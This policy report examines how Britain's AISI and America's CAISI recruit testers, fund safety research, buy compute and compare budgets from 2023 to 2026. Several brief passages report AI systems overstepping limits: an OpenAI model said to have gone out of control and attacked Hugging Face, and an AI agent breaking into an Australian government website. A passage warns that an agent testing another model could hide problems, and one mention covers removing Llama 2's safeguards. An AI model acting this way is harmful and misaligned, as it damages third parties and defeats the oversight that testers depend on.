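A government that wants its own testers has to compete with AI companies for a small group of people. Michael Kratsios told a House committee in July 2026 that people with the skills to test models could easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He wanted CAISI to attract them for "tours of duty", in which they would work in government for a while and then return to industry. That would make low public pay easier to accept, but the centre would lose someone who knew its methods each time a tester left, and a tester who expects to work for a developer next year may be slow to criticise it.

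Britain has had more success. AISI has recruited over 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*. In mid-2026 it had more than three times as many staff as CAISI and almost six times the funding, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Money therefore explains much of the difference, though not necessarily all of it. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took over as head of CAISI, and in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. These decisions might well deter researchers who care about publishing or job security.

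AISI still works within civil service rules. According to one of its job advertisements, candidates typically take technical tests and then meet a cross-section of the team, a team leader and senior managers. AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts and sponsor their visas, but some posts require security vetting, which usually means at least two years of recent residence in Britain, or ten for the highest clearance. A researcher who moves from San Francisco may be able to start work on published models but have to wait years to see secret intelligence about how criminals or foreign states use them, and a larger budget does not shorten that wait.

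New recruits also need models to test. Anyone can pay to send questions to a commercial model, which is enough for many experiments. But researchers usually need the developer's consent to test a model before its release or study its internal workings. AISI advertises priority access to leading models as a reason to work there. CAISI has voluntary agreements with developers, but Transformer reports that neither the companies nor other federal agencies have to act on its findings. The same article notes that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models listed several weaknesses found by AISI and none found by CAISI. That may reflect AISI's larger staff as much as better access.

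Training new researchers takes longest. In June 2026 UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, announced up to £60 million for two university laboratories that will work on new kinds of AI. Each was to receive about £8 million at first, with the rest depending on an autumn assessment. The plan sets aside £2 million per laboratory for at least ten doctoral students. A British doctorate usually takes three to four years, so students who began in autumn 2026 will finish around 2030. Safety research is not the laboratories' main purpose, so only some of these students are likely to go into it.

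### From call to grant

Governments can avoid much of this recruitment by paying researchers who already have jobs elsewhere. AISI first tried this with the Systemic Safety Grants, which the British government announced at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. AISI opened applications on 15 October, almost five months later, and eventually gave 20 projects up to £200,000 each, according to the AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience*.

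The £5 million Challenge Fund followed on 5 March 2025, for research on questions such as how to protect critical systems and prevent misuse (Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*). Its grants of £50,000 to £200,000 could pay for 25 to 100 projects. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* page set out a timetable of two to four weeks to shortlist an application, about two weeks to develop it in full and up to four more to decide, so an applicant could expect an answer within about ten weeks.

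The Alignment Project was larger and ran later than planned. AISI opened the call on 30 July 2025, gave applicants six weeks, and aimed to decide between 5 and 19 November, 98 to 112 days after the call opened (AI Security Institute, *How to apply*). Ministers announced the first 60 grants on 20 February 2026, day 205 (UK government, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*). Some winners may have heard earlier, since the announcement coincided with an international AI summit in India. By then the fund had grown from just over £15 million to £27 million, as OpenAI, Microsoft and others joined.

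Seven months is reasonable for a new international fund, and close to the 210 days between the law and the first grant in the invented example of a payment-network failure. But that covers only contracting, and the winners then had to hire people and do the research. AISI pays monthly in arrears, after grantees report on their progress, and in advance only in exceptional cases. A large university can cover a few months of salaries while it waits, but a new non-profit may not be able to.

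The applications give a rough idea of how much more money the field could have used. The AI Security Institute (AISI) received more than 800 from 466 institutions in 42 countries and shortlisted 101, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The average grant was about £450,000, so funding the 41 shortlisted proposals that went unfunded would have cost around £18 million. AISI presumably had good reasons for turning some of them down, so £18 million is closer to a ceiling than an estimate for that shortlist. The roughly 700 it rejected earlier may include good ideas as well as many poor ones. Spending the extra £120 million of October 2026 entirely on grants of the same size would require about 267 projects, more than two and a half times as many as AISI shortlisted.

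Reviewing proposals also takes up the time of scarce technical staff. AISI offered each shortlisted applicant a "research sponsor" to help improve the proposal over four weeks. There were 101 proposals and not much more than 100 technical staff, or nearly one proposal per technical employee, and staff who are helping applicants have less time to test models. Outside reviewers can do part of the work, though the best qualified will often be applicants themselves.

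The government said in February that a second round would open in the summer. AISI later said on its website, without giving a reason, that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. Researchers who had spent the spring preparing proposals, or had put off another job, will be warier next time. The National Science Foundation could commit its money quickly after Sputnik because it had a backlog of good proposals, and a funder that opens and closes programmes with little warning will struggle to build one.

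### AI systems as researchers

The shortage of researchers would matter less if each one could do more. AI agents can now write much of the code for an experiment, run it and analyse the results. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a safety researcher spends 40 percent of the week on these tasks and that agents cut that time by 90 percent. The researcher could then do about 56 percent more work. An agency would need nearly four times the budget to get the same increase by hiring, if the wage elasticity of labour supply is 0.5.

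Agents might also raise the elasticity itself. The Alignment Project's first grants went to economists, mathematicians and cognitive scientists as well as computer scientists, and with agents, such researchers may no longer need a team of engineers to test an idea on a real model. But agents need computing power, and they do little to speed up security vetting or negotiations with developers over access. If vetting and negotiations take up most of the week, even very good agents will make only a modest difference.

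There is little direct evidence on safety research. Capable agents had been on sale for some time when Kratsios told Congress that testers were hard to recruit, and AISI still says it is growing rapidly and needs talented people. Agents have evidently not ended the shortage, but they may have eased it, because testers also had more work as developers released more capable models.

Safety researchers also have to check the agents' work more carefully than most users would. FedScoop reported that, in the week Kratsios testified, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had gone out of control and carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. An agent that helps test another model could make mistakes or hide a problem in ways that are hard to spot in thousands of lines of results. Experienced researchers are best able to spot them, and governments are already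 struggling to hire these researchers.

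## Buying computing power quickly

How long a government waits for computing power depends mainly on where the chips have to be and what it wants to run on them. Computing power is easier to get than researchers, because cloud companies rent it by the hour to almost anyone who can pay. But in May 2026, American intelligence agencies still could not run the newest versions of ChatGPT on their classified networks, even though they had White House backing for $9 billion of new chips.

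### Five ways to get compute

| Route | Wait | Cost | Security | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent from a cloud company | Minutes to weeks, if the company has chips free | An hourly price, with nothing left at the end | Fine for published models; secret work needs a separate cloud | The company owns the machines and sets the terms |
| Buy chips for an existing site | Months, if the site has spare power and cooling | A large payment at the start, then electricity and staff | As good as the site | The government decides who uses them |
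| Build a data centre | Usually one to several years | The largest payment at the start | Can suit secret work from the outset | The government decides who uses it |
| Accept credits from an AI company | Days to weeks after an agreement | Little or no public money | The company may see what testers are doing | The company chooses the models and limits |
| Order priority under emergency powers | Shortens the queue for chips, but not the building work | Roughly the market price | As good as the site | The government goes first and other customers wait |

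Renting is quickest, but owning is cheaper if the machine stays busy for years. Isambard-AI, Britain's largest AI supercomputer, cost about £225 million and has 5,448 Nvidia chips. If researchers keep it busy 80 percent of the time for five years, it will deliver about 190 million chip-hours at roughly £1.20 each, before electricity and staff. Cloud companies have often charged about twice that for similar chips. But a government that needed the machine for only one year would pay nearly £6 per chip-hour, so renting makes more sense for an emergency.

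An owner in a hurry can build a data centre quickly. Elon Musk's company xAI built its Colossus cluster in just over four months, when 16 months would normally be impressive, according to *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI. Supplying the electricity usually takes longer, and power plants larger than 3 gigawatts have historically taken about five years to build.

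Chips also lose value while they sit in storage. Berg and Ho assume that a dollar buys 30 percent more computing each year. On that assumption, a government that stored its chips for two years until their building was ready could have bought about 70 percent more computing for the same money by ordering them at the end of that period.

Credits let governments get computing power without building anything or going through most of the budget process. On 24 October 2026 the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab with backing of up to £300 million, of which £100 million is public money, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). OpenAI is to give £100 million in compute and model credits, plus access to its most capable relevant models, and Anthropic is to give up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. In June, Amazon Web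 Services (AWS) offered American intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in cloud credits, according to Konkel's *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry’s classified workloads* (2026).

Credits probably cost companies less than their face value. If answering a question costs a company 40 percent of what it charges (an invented figure), £100 million of model credits costs it £40 million. The recipient still saves the full £100 million if it would otherwise have paid that much. But model credits only pay for using a model, so researchers cannot spend them on training one or studying its inner workings. An institute that uses a company's credits to test that company's models also depends on the company it is evaluating.

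The fifth route would probably use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the American government put its orders ahead of other customers'. Berg and Ho note that officials used it more than 100 times during the Covid-19 pandemic. President Trump invoked it on 17 June 2026 to increase munitions production, according to DefenseScoop's *Trump’s budget supplemental would secure billions for munitions, emerging defense tech* (2026). The government could use similar powers to put a testing centre's order ahead of Nvidia's other orders. It could not increase the supply of chips much, because Nvidia relies heavily on factories in Taiwan, where the Act does not apply.

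### What $100 million buys

The H100, an Nvidia chip that went on sale in 2022, is the usual unit for comparing amounts of compute. Many cloud companies charged between $2 and $4 an hour for one in 2025. At $3 an hour, $100 million buys about 33 million chip-hours, enough to run about 3,800 chips continuously for a year. Prices move with demand, and if they rose to $6 an hour, the same money would buy half as much.

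To compare that with real experiments, researchers count arithmetic operations. Training a language model takes roughly six operations per parameter (a number the model adjusts as it learns) for each token (a fragment of text) it reads. An H100 can in theory do nearly 1,000 trillion operations a second, but large training runs achieve perhaps 40 percent of that.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues, some of them from AISI, tested whether removing dangerous biology from a model's training text would keep the model from learning it. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens. Each run takes about 2.3 × 10²² operations, or 16,000 chip-hours. The table compares this with two other safety projects and with Grok 3, an xAI model from early 2025 that Berg and Ho estimate took about 4 × 10²⁶ operations to train.

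| Project | Chip-hours | Cost at $3 an hour | How many $100 million would buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the safeguards from Meta's Llama 2 models (Lermen and colleagues, 2023) | Fewer than 70 | Under $200 per model | More than 500,000 |
| One *Deep Ignorance* training run | 16,000 | $47,000 | 2,100 |
| Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's tools for studying the inside of its Gemma models (2024) | 44,000 | $130,000 | 760 |
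| Training Grok 3 | 280 million | $830 million | About an eighth of one |

The chip-hours are estimates, except those for Llama 2, which come from the researchers' budget of under $200. They leave out failed runs and preparatory experiments, which could easily double or triple a project's cost. Even so, $100 million would pay for more work of the first three kinds than the field currently has the people to do. Split evenly among the 60 projects that AISI's first alignment fund supported, it would buy each one more than half a million chip-hours.

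However, published experiments may be small partly because researchers could not afford larger ones, so past use is a poor guide to what they would do with more computing power. A method that works on a model with 7 billion parameters may fail on one a hundred times larger. $100 million would not cover repeating even one experiment at the scale of Grok 3, which is now an old model.

Rented chips also cannot run a leading commercial model unless its developer hands over the weights, the parameters that make up the model. Few developers will put them on a machine shared with hundreds of university users. A safety institute that wants to study the internals of an unreleased model may therefore need a site almost as secure as an intelligence agency's.

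### The intelligence agencies' chips

The shortage that led to the $9 billion request had built up over several years. American intelligence agencies run most of their classified AI on AWS networks, and they had not budgeted enough for facilities that could hold the latest chips, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI*. By May 2026 the newest versions of ChatGPT needed Nvidia's Grace Blackwell superchip, and the shortage was keeping the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA) from testing or using them.

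Anthropic's Mythos model made the problem more urgent. The company released it in April to only a few agencies, banks and other firms because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Mythos could run on older chips, though less efficiently. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, let the NSA keep using it even though the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain threat.

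Officials acted because they feared falling behind, not because an accident or attack had forced them to. They moved $800 million immediately, about 9 percent of what they wanted. Contracts also caused part of the delay. OpenAI's Pentagon contract did not cover the NSA, so the NSA needed a separate agreement before it could use ChatGPT on any chip. The agency could run some problems on ordinary commercial machines, but that might expose classified information.

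The rest of the money is hard to trace through Congress because the request for it is secret. The emergency request of 24 June contained $12.1 billion for "other classified programs", which was large enough to include this money. CSIS assumed that only about $1 billion of that line was for the war with Iran and the rest was for classified purchases and intelligence work.

A month later Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told senators that the package included "advanced computing". He grouped it with drones, satellites and cyber defences, at a total of $11.6 billion, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *FY26 Supplemental Written Statement* (2026). That total almost exactly matches three other lines in the request combined. The line most likely to include computing, "cybersecurity and autonomy", was only $5.1 billion, so if the whole $9 billion was in the package, most of it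 was probably in the classified line.

Hegseth also argued that adversaries do not follow a budget cycle that fixes requests years before anyone spends the money. That complaint is reasonable for chips, since Nvidia typically releases a new one every year, but the emergency route was no faster than the regular budget cycle.

House Republicans then tried reconciliation. Their budget resolution allowed the Intelligence Committee to write legislation that would add as much as $13 billion to deficits through 2036, Fortune (2026) reported. The House adopted the resolution on 22 July, in what PBS's *House Republicans adopt $95 billion package for the Iran war* (2026) calls a "long-shot effort". By late November the Republicans' reconciliation plans appeared to have reached a dead end, according to Defense Daily's *Coons*.

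The House Intelligence Committee approved a 2027 policy bill that would increase investment in AI, ExecutiveGov reported, but the bill only authorises spending and does not provide the money. In June, Trump ordered intelligence agencies to buy AI faster, according to ExecutiveBiz's *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI*, but he could not fund the purchases himself.

The stopgap due by 11 December was another chance to provide the money, but Defense Daily's *White House Seeks Exemptions In Next CR For Munitions Boosts* does not list computing among the main exceptions that the White House requested. *Quote of the Day* (Rosenberg, 2026) reported on 4 December that Rosa DeLauro, the senior Democrat on the House Appropriations Committee, had warned that the talks could collapse if leaders added many other items. More than six months after the White House approved the request,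 Congress had passed none of the bills that seemed likely to carry the money.

Even with the money, the agencies would have had to wait for secure buildings. A $50 billion expansion of AWS's government cloud, announced in 2025 before the agencies made their request, may shorten the delay.

### The Pentagon's $46 billion

The Pentagon requested $46 billion for fiscal 2027 to replace scattered computing systems with a single government-owned one, MeriTalk reported. That is about five times the intelligence agencies' request, and the two requests may overlap.

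The largest published plan is the AI Arsenal, at $29.5 billion. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*, the Pentagon would build secure data centres at several sites while buying the chips and supercomputers for them. Doing both at once, as with the vaccine factories of 2020, saves time if everything goes well, but if the buildings are late, the Pentagon will own chips it cannot use yet. An official told DefenseScoop that government ownership would make the most of federal buying power and support AI across the whole government. The plan is for using AI, and DefenseScoop does not mention any money for safety testing.

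All $46 billion depended on reconciliation. Jules Hurst, then the Pentagon's acting comptroller, said in April that officials had used the reconciliation part of the budget for one-off increases and wanted more freedom over when to commit the money, according to the Congressional Research Service. One $4.2 billion line for AI infrastructure had received nothing in either of the two previous years, as Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military’s own AI infrastructure* reports, so it had no existing budget to rely on if reconciliation failed.

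By August, three of the four defence committees had published bills, and none included any of the $350 billion requested through reconciliation (Forecast International, *How Congress Is Reshaping the Pentagon’s FY27 Spending Plans*, 2026). Republicans discussed a smaller package with $60 billion for the Pentagon, mainly to replace munitions. Senate appropriators later moved nearly $69 billion of the $350 billion into their regular bill, but MeriTalk lists the main items as missile defence, drones and munitions. House appropriators were wary of data centres, and their bill required scrutiny of those proposed for military bases (Picon, *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan*, 2026).

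John Thune, the Senate majority leader, said on 18 November that it was still an "open question" whether Republicans had the votes for the full package, CBS News reported in *Thune says it's still an "open question"*. Days later Chris Coons, who is due to lead the Senate's defence appropriators from January, predicted a total defence budget closer to $1 trillion than to the $1.5 trillion requested. Congress could still fund some of the AI infrastructure in 2027, but when it had to choose, it put funding for weapons that were running out ahead of funding for new computing capacity.

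### A project on the scale of Apollo

In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop AI as capable as people. Berg and Ho worked out how much computing such a project could buy. At its peak the Manhattan Project cost 0.4 percent of America's national output, a share equal to about $122 billion a year in 2025. The Apollo moon programme reached 0.8 percent, or $244 billion.

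For their main calculation they assumed three years of spending at Apollo's level, with 80 percent going to hardware. A dollar of hardware buys 22 billion operations a second in the first year and 30 percent more each year after that. By the end of the three years, the hardware can in theory do about 1.7 × 10²² operations a second. The project then trains a single model for 100 days. It reaches 40 percent of the theoretical speed, but using less precise arithmetic doubles that, so the training run totals about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations. Spending at the Manhattan Project's level would give half that total.

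Berg and Ho checked this against a projection of Nvidia's sales. If the government took over most of the AI chips in the United States, the project would have the equivalent of 27 million H100s, enough for about 3 × 10²⁹ operations. Their final estimate was roughly 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027, about 500 times the largest training run when they wrote. One percent of the 27 million would be about 50 times the number of chips in Isambard-AI.

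Berg and Ho estimated that the project would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City uses on average. Companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired generation in 2027, and Berg and Ho thought the government could secure enough of it under the Defense Production Act, at a typical cost of about $8 billion. Their 7.4 gigawatt estimate may be too low. Today's H100 servers would need about 38 gigawatts for that many chips, and the estimate is lower partly because it assumes that chips become 40 percent more efficient each year. Berg and Ho also list 40 percent utilisation among their power assumptions. If they cut the electricity in proportion, they cut it too much, because a chip can draw nearly full power while doing 40 percent of the arithmetic it theoretically could. Without that cut, the project would need about 18.5 gigawatts, more than twice the planned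 gas generation.

The estimate also assumes ample political support, no war over Taiwan and no rise in chip prices from the extra demand. By 2026 demand was already so high that Anthropic had suffered outages and sometimes rationed its service at peak hours, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Congress had also declined to provide $46 billion, let alone $122 billion.

Private spending has since passed what Berg and Ho treated as a national effort. In February 2026 Amazon expected to invest about $200 billion that year, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, planned at least $175 billion. Not all of that is for AI, but together it is more than an Apollo-scale project would spend. A government that started now could not build such a project by the end of 2027. It could get compute sooner by taking over machines that companies already run, which Berg and Ho estimated would give the largest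 project four to five times as much compute. That would take compute away from everyone else, including the companies' own safety researchers.

### Public machines for researchers

University researchers need far less than this, and governments have built or borrowed machines for them. Britain's AI Research Resource began with two, Dawn in Cambridge and Isambard-AI in Bristol. Ministers announced £225 million for Isambard-AI on 1 November 2023, during the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety. A first group of 168 chips was working in 2024, and researchers could test their programs on it while engineers built the rest. The full machine opened on 17 July 2025, 624 days after the announcement.

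In August 2024, the new Labour government withdrew the money for Edinburgh's supercomputer and £500 million for expanding the AI Research Resource. It kept Isambard-AI, whose supplier was already at work. In January 2025, Labour changed course and promised to make the AI Research Resource 20 times larger by 2030. The Edinburgh supercomputer has since been revived and will serve science in general.

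The United States mostly used computers that already existed. A law of 1 January 2021 set up a task force to plan a National AI Research Resource, and two years later the task force recommended spending $2.6 billion over six years. Congress did not fund the plan. On 30 October 2023 President Biden ordered the National Science Foundation to start a pilot within 90 days. The agency started it in 86, using government supercomputers and contributions from companies. Nvidia offered $30 million in computing and software, and Microsoft offered $20 million in cloud credits. The first 35 projects received computer time in May 2024, about 190 days after the order. The pilot was more than a year faster than Isambard-AI, but it added little new computing power.

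Neither country appears to reserve a fixed share of this computing power for safety research. The American pilot's first call invited work on safe and trustworthy AI, and OpenAI offered up to $1 million in model credits for research on safety and AI's effects on society. Britain promised AISI priority on its public machines, which helps AISI's own staff more than outside researchers. AISI's alignment fund offered grantees up to £5 million in AWS credits.

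Reserving even 5 percent of Isambard-AI would provide about 2.4 million chip-hours a year, enough for some 150 training runs like those in *Deep Ignorance*. Renting the same amount at $3 per chip-hour would cost about $7 million. The government could reserve the time without buying any chips, but scientists in other fields would have to wait longer to use the machine.

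## What governments have paid for AI safety since 2023

Governments began paying for AI safety before any AI accident had frightened many voters. On 24 April 2023 the British government promised £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. OpenAI had released ChatGPT 145 days earlier, on 30 November 2022. The release is the closest thing to a shock in this case because it surprised ministers and voters, though it caused no emergency.

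### Britain's institute, 2023 to 2026

Ministers wanted the taskforce to build up Britain's AI industry as well as work on safety, and they modelled it on the team that had bought the country's Covid-19 vaccines. It shifted towards testing after Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had warned publicly about advanced AI, became its chairman in June. It named its first outside partners in September. In November, during the Bletchley Park summit, the government turned it into the AI Safety Institute, which ministers renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

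The £100 million was start-up money with no fixed period. When AISI opened, the government promised to repeat the taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed the money. That promise was probably worth more than the original sum, because it let the institute offer jobs lasting beyond one Budget.

In March 2024, the UK government's *Spring Budget puts UK on fast-track to becoming science and technology superpower* (2024) referred to £100 million "already invested" in AISI. The institute was four months old and much smaller than it is now, so "invested" almost certainly meant promised. The same announcement presented £50 million over five years for the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for data science and AI, as a way to keep the country ahead in AI safety. The Turing Institute also works on health, the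 environment and defence, so counting its whole grant as safety funding would overstate the total considerably.

At the Budget on 6 March 2024, 317 days after the promise of £100 million, the UK government said that AISI had tested leading models both before and after their release, which no government had done before. The 2023 programme therefore produced results faster than most of the research programmes that followed Sputnik or SARS, partly because a first round of tests needs a small team and access to a model, but no new building.

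### The package of 24 October 2026

Britain made its next large promise four days before the Budget of 28 October 2026. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists the items, and the table shows those for security and one for economic research.

| Item | Sum | Period stated | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | £120 million extra | None | Testing models, research and technical standards |
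| AI Biosecurity Lab | £100 million | None | Using AI to detect outbreaks and develop vaccines and treatments |
| Other biosecurity work | £65 million | None | Disease surveillance and treatments for priority diseases |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70 million | None | Using AI to find weak points in infrastructure and the wider economy |
| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | None | Using AI agents to defend against cyber attacks |
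| AI Economics Institute | £23 million extra | Three years | Studying AI's effects on jobs and growth |

The five security items total £415 million, of which AISI gets 29 percent. The rest mostly pays for using AI to defend against disease and hackers. That work does not test whether a model will obey its operators, though it may be money well spent. The Cabinet Office says the Biosecurity Lab will begin with early detection and medical countermeasures and will be an independent non-profit organisation, so it will not be part of AISI.

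The package also includes £60 million to invest in British AI companies and £60 million to buy research from them. Some of the research money is for AI security and assurance, but HM Treasury does not say how much. The items with stated totals add up to about £620 million, which is consistent with the "£600m+" quoted by the head of techUK, an industry group. AISI's share of the £620 million is 19 percent.

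How much AISI's budget will grow depends on how many years the £120 million covers, which is not stated. AISI seems to have been spending about £64 million a year in 2026, an estimate from published comparisons with its American counterpart. If the £120 million is for a single year, AISI's budget almost triples. If it covers three years, like the money for the AI Economics Institute, AISI gets £40 million more a year, an increase of about 60 percent. Three years is more likely, because governments rarely triple an institute's budget for one year and then cut it back. A 60 percent increase would also be much easier to spend well, because there are few researchers to hire.

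### CAISI's ten million dollars

The United States set up its AI safety institute at almost the same time as Britain but has spent far less on it. President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, and two days later the administration announced the US AI Safety Institute. The institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards. Congress first funded it in a law of 9 March 2024, which allowed up to $10 million. In November 2024 the institute published the results of its first pre-release test of a model, run jointly with Britain's AISI on a version of Anthropic's Claude.

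The institute then got the same $10 million in fiscal 2025 and fiscal 2026, FedScoop reported. Under the 2026 budget agreement, which Federal Budget IQ quotes, NIST was to spend at least $55 million on AI, with "up to" $10 million of it going through the centre, so NIST could give the centre less than $10 million.

Transformer reports that the centre's 2026 funding also included a loan of $10 million over two years from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government computers. The loan brought the centre's total for the year to about $15 million, but the centre may have to repay it from later budgets. The fund has prioritised full repayment since May 2025, although it may still accept partial repayment for urgent cybersecurity and modernisation projects, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal*. Zoe Lofgren, the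 senior Democrat on the House science committee, proposed an amendment on reimbursing loans in June but then withdrew it. The fund is also unlikely to provide much future growth, because both chambers propose to give it $5 million in fiscal 2027 for the whole civilian government, half of what it lent to CAISI.

Several people have proposed more money for the centre, but none of the larger sums below had become law by 5 December 2026.

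| Proposal for CAISI | Date | Amount a year | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 budget | January 2026 | Up to $10 million | Law |
| President's request for fiscal 2027 | April 2026 | $27 million | Request |
| H.R. 9363 | 25 June 2026 | $20 million | Authorisation, approved in committee |
| Amendment to H.R. 9363 | 25 June 2026 | $100 million | Withdrawn |

The president's request is the most detailed of these. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026) says it included about $11 million more for testing American and foreign models and $5 million for research and for publishing the results. It would also pay for 34 new AI posts. The new money comes to about $470,000 per post, which presumably covers some computing as well as salaries. Two months after the request, the administration stopped the centre from publishing its evaluations.

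The administration proposed increasing CAISI's budget while cutting that of its parent agency, NIST. It asked for $853.9 million for NIST in fiscal 2027, 54 percent less than in 2026. The cut is less drastic than that percentage suggests, because about $663 million of it consists of one-off local projects that members of Congress had added the year before. Another $175 million comes from closing a programme that advises small manufacturers. The remaining cuts total about $155 million, roughly ten times the proposed increase for CAISI.

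H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would put the centre into law, so that a later president could not simply close it. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, wrote the bill, and the House science committee approved it 29 to 0. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). That is $7 million less than the president had requested, and even if the bill passed, appropriators could keep the centre at $10 million.

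Obernolte himself called $20 million "insufficient" and offered the amendment to raise it to $100 million, but then withdrew it. Roll Call reported that he told the committee nobody could yet know how much the centre needed. Transformer instead attributes the low figure to a House rule that kept the bill from exceeding $20 million. Its sources said this rule stopped the larger amendments before anyone formally introduced them, but the House Science Committee lists Obernolte's amendment as withdrawn. Both explanations could be partly true, since a sponsor who expects to lose on procedure has a good reason to say the number needs more work. Obernolte also withdrew an amendment to lift the bill's cap on the number of technical experts the centre could hire.

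Support for a permanent centre predates the incidents of 2026. A Senate committee approved a bill to establish one in 2024, and four senators from both parties reintroduced it on 26 February 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*. In an April letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), a coalition that included Carnegie Mellon University and the software company Workday asked House appropriators to increase funding for NIST and CAISI. So a proposal was ready and faced no organised opposition in either party, a stronger position than many programmes are in when a shock arrives.

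The spending bills for fiscal 2027 are less encouraging. The House committee approved its bill on 13 May by 32 votes to 28 (House Appropriations Committee, *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). *House panel reins in Trump's proposed cuts to science funding* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) puts the bill's total for NIST at $1.3 billion, about $450 million more than the president requested, but much of the difference is for local projects and programmes outside research. Without local projects, NIST's research account would get $725 million, a cut of $119 million, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies*. Any increase for CAISI would therefore have to come from other laboratories' share of a shrinking account.

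The Senate Appropriations Committee released its version in November. Its *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* supports AI research at NIST and two other agencies in general terms, alongside quantum science and weather. The bill totals $81.1 billion and the House version $80 billion, but those totals do not determine what CAISI will get. In 2026 the agreement that accompanied the law set the centre's funding ceiling, and the chambers would have to agree on a new one. The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026) reported that, as of mid-November, committee chair Susan Collins had not said whether the committee would meet to debate the bills. Until Congress finishes, the stopgap keeps the centre's funding at roughly last year's level.

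The centre's name and leadership have also changed repeatedly. In June 2025 the Trump administration dropped "safety" from the name and called it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, and H.R. 9363 would give it a fourth name. The White House removed its director, Collin Burns, in April, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months. The head of NIST has been acting director since then. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), officials recently told the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some observers think this might bring the centre more money, while others fear that the centre will lose its independence.

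### Why the published comparisons differ

Transformer wrote in mid-2026 that AISI had almost six times CAISI's funding. In November the Associated Press reported that AISI's budget was about eight times CAISI's. The ratios differ because Transformer includes half of the loan in CAISI's funding, while the Associated Press counts only the $10 million a year from Congress. Britain announced more money between the two articles, but that does not explain the gap.

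A British budget of about $85 million fits both comparisons. It is 5.7 times $15 million and 8.5 times $10 million, which a journalist could reasonably round to "almost six" and "about eight". At $1.33 to the pound, $85 million is roughly £64 million, the estimate of AISI's yearly spending used above. That estimate could easily be off by a few million in either direction.

Counting all of NIST's AI spending, rather than only CAISI's share, changes the comparison much more. NIST spent about $56 million on AI in fiscal 2026, and AISI's budget is only 1.5 times as large. Some of NIST's spending outside CAISI went on work that AISI might do in Britain, such as developing ways to measure how reliable a system is. But the total also includes standards and measurement work with little connection to dangerous models, so it overstates American spending on AI safety.

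The ratio could soon change a lot. If AISI's £120 million covers three years, its budget rises to about $138 million a year, nearly 14 times the $10 million that Congress gives CAISI, or about five times the $27 million in the president's request. For most purposes the absolute gap is more informative than these ratios. Britain spends roughly $75 million a year more on its institute than Congress gives the American one, which is a very large difference for such a small field, though a tiny part of either country's budget.

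### Canada, Australia, Japan and the European Union

Canada's government promised C$50 million over five years for a safety institute in April 2024 and opened it 219 days later, on 12 November. That is about US$7 million a year, a little less than CAISI gets in the US, though Canada's economy is less than a tenth the size of the US economy.

Australia announced an AI safety institute in November 2025 and committed A$29.9 million to it. If the money is spread over four years, as is common for Australian budget measures, it comes to roughly US$5 million a year. The announcement came about seven months before an AI agent broke into an Australian government website, so the funding was not a response to that incident.

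Japan opened its institute in February 2024 inside an existing government technology agency, and several ministries take part, so its cost is hard to separate from theirs. The European Union's AI Office enforces the AI Act and also promotes the use of AI. In 2025 the European Commission invited bids for about €9 million of outside help with assessing the risks of the most capable models. That figure excludes the office's own staff, who do some testing along with much other work.

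These figures are not strictly comparable, since some include staff and computers and others do not, but the order of magnitude is fairly clear. Outside Britain, a national institute typically costs between $5 million and $15 million a year. Governments set these budgets without an AI disaster to react to. They were responding to the success of ChatGPT and its successors, to warnings from researchers, and probably to one another, since several announced institutes around the international summits that began at Bletchley Park.

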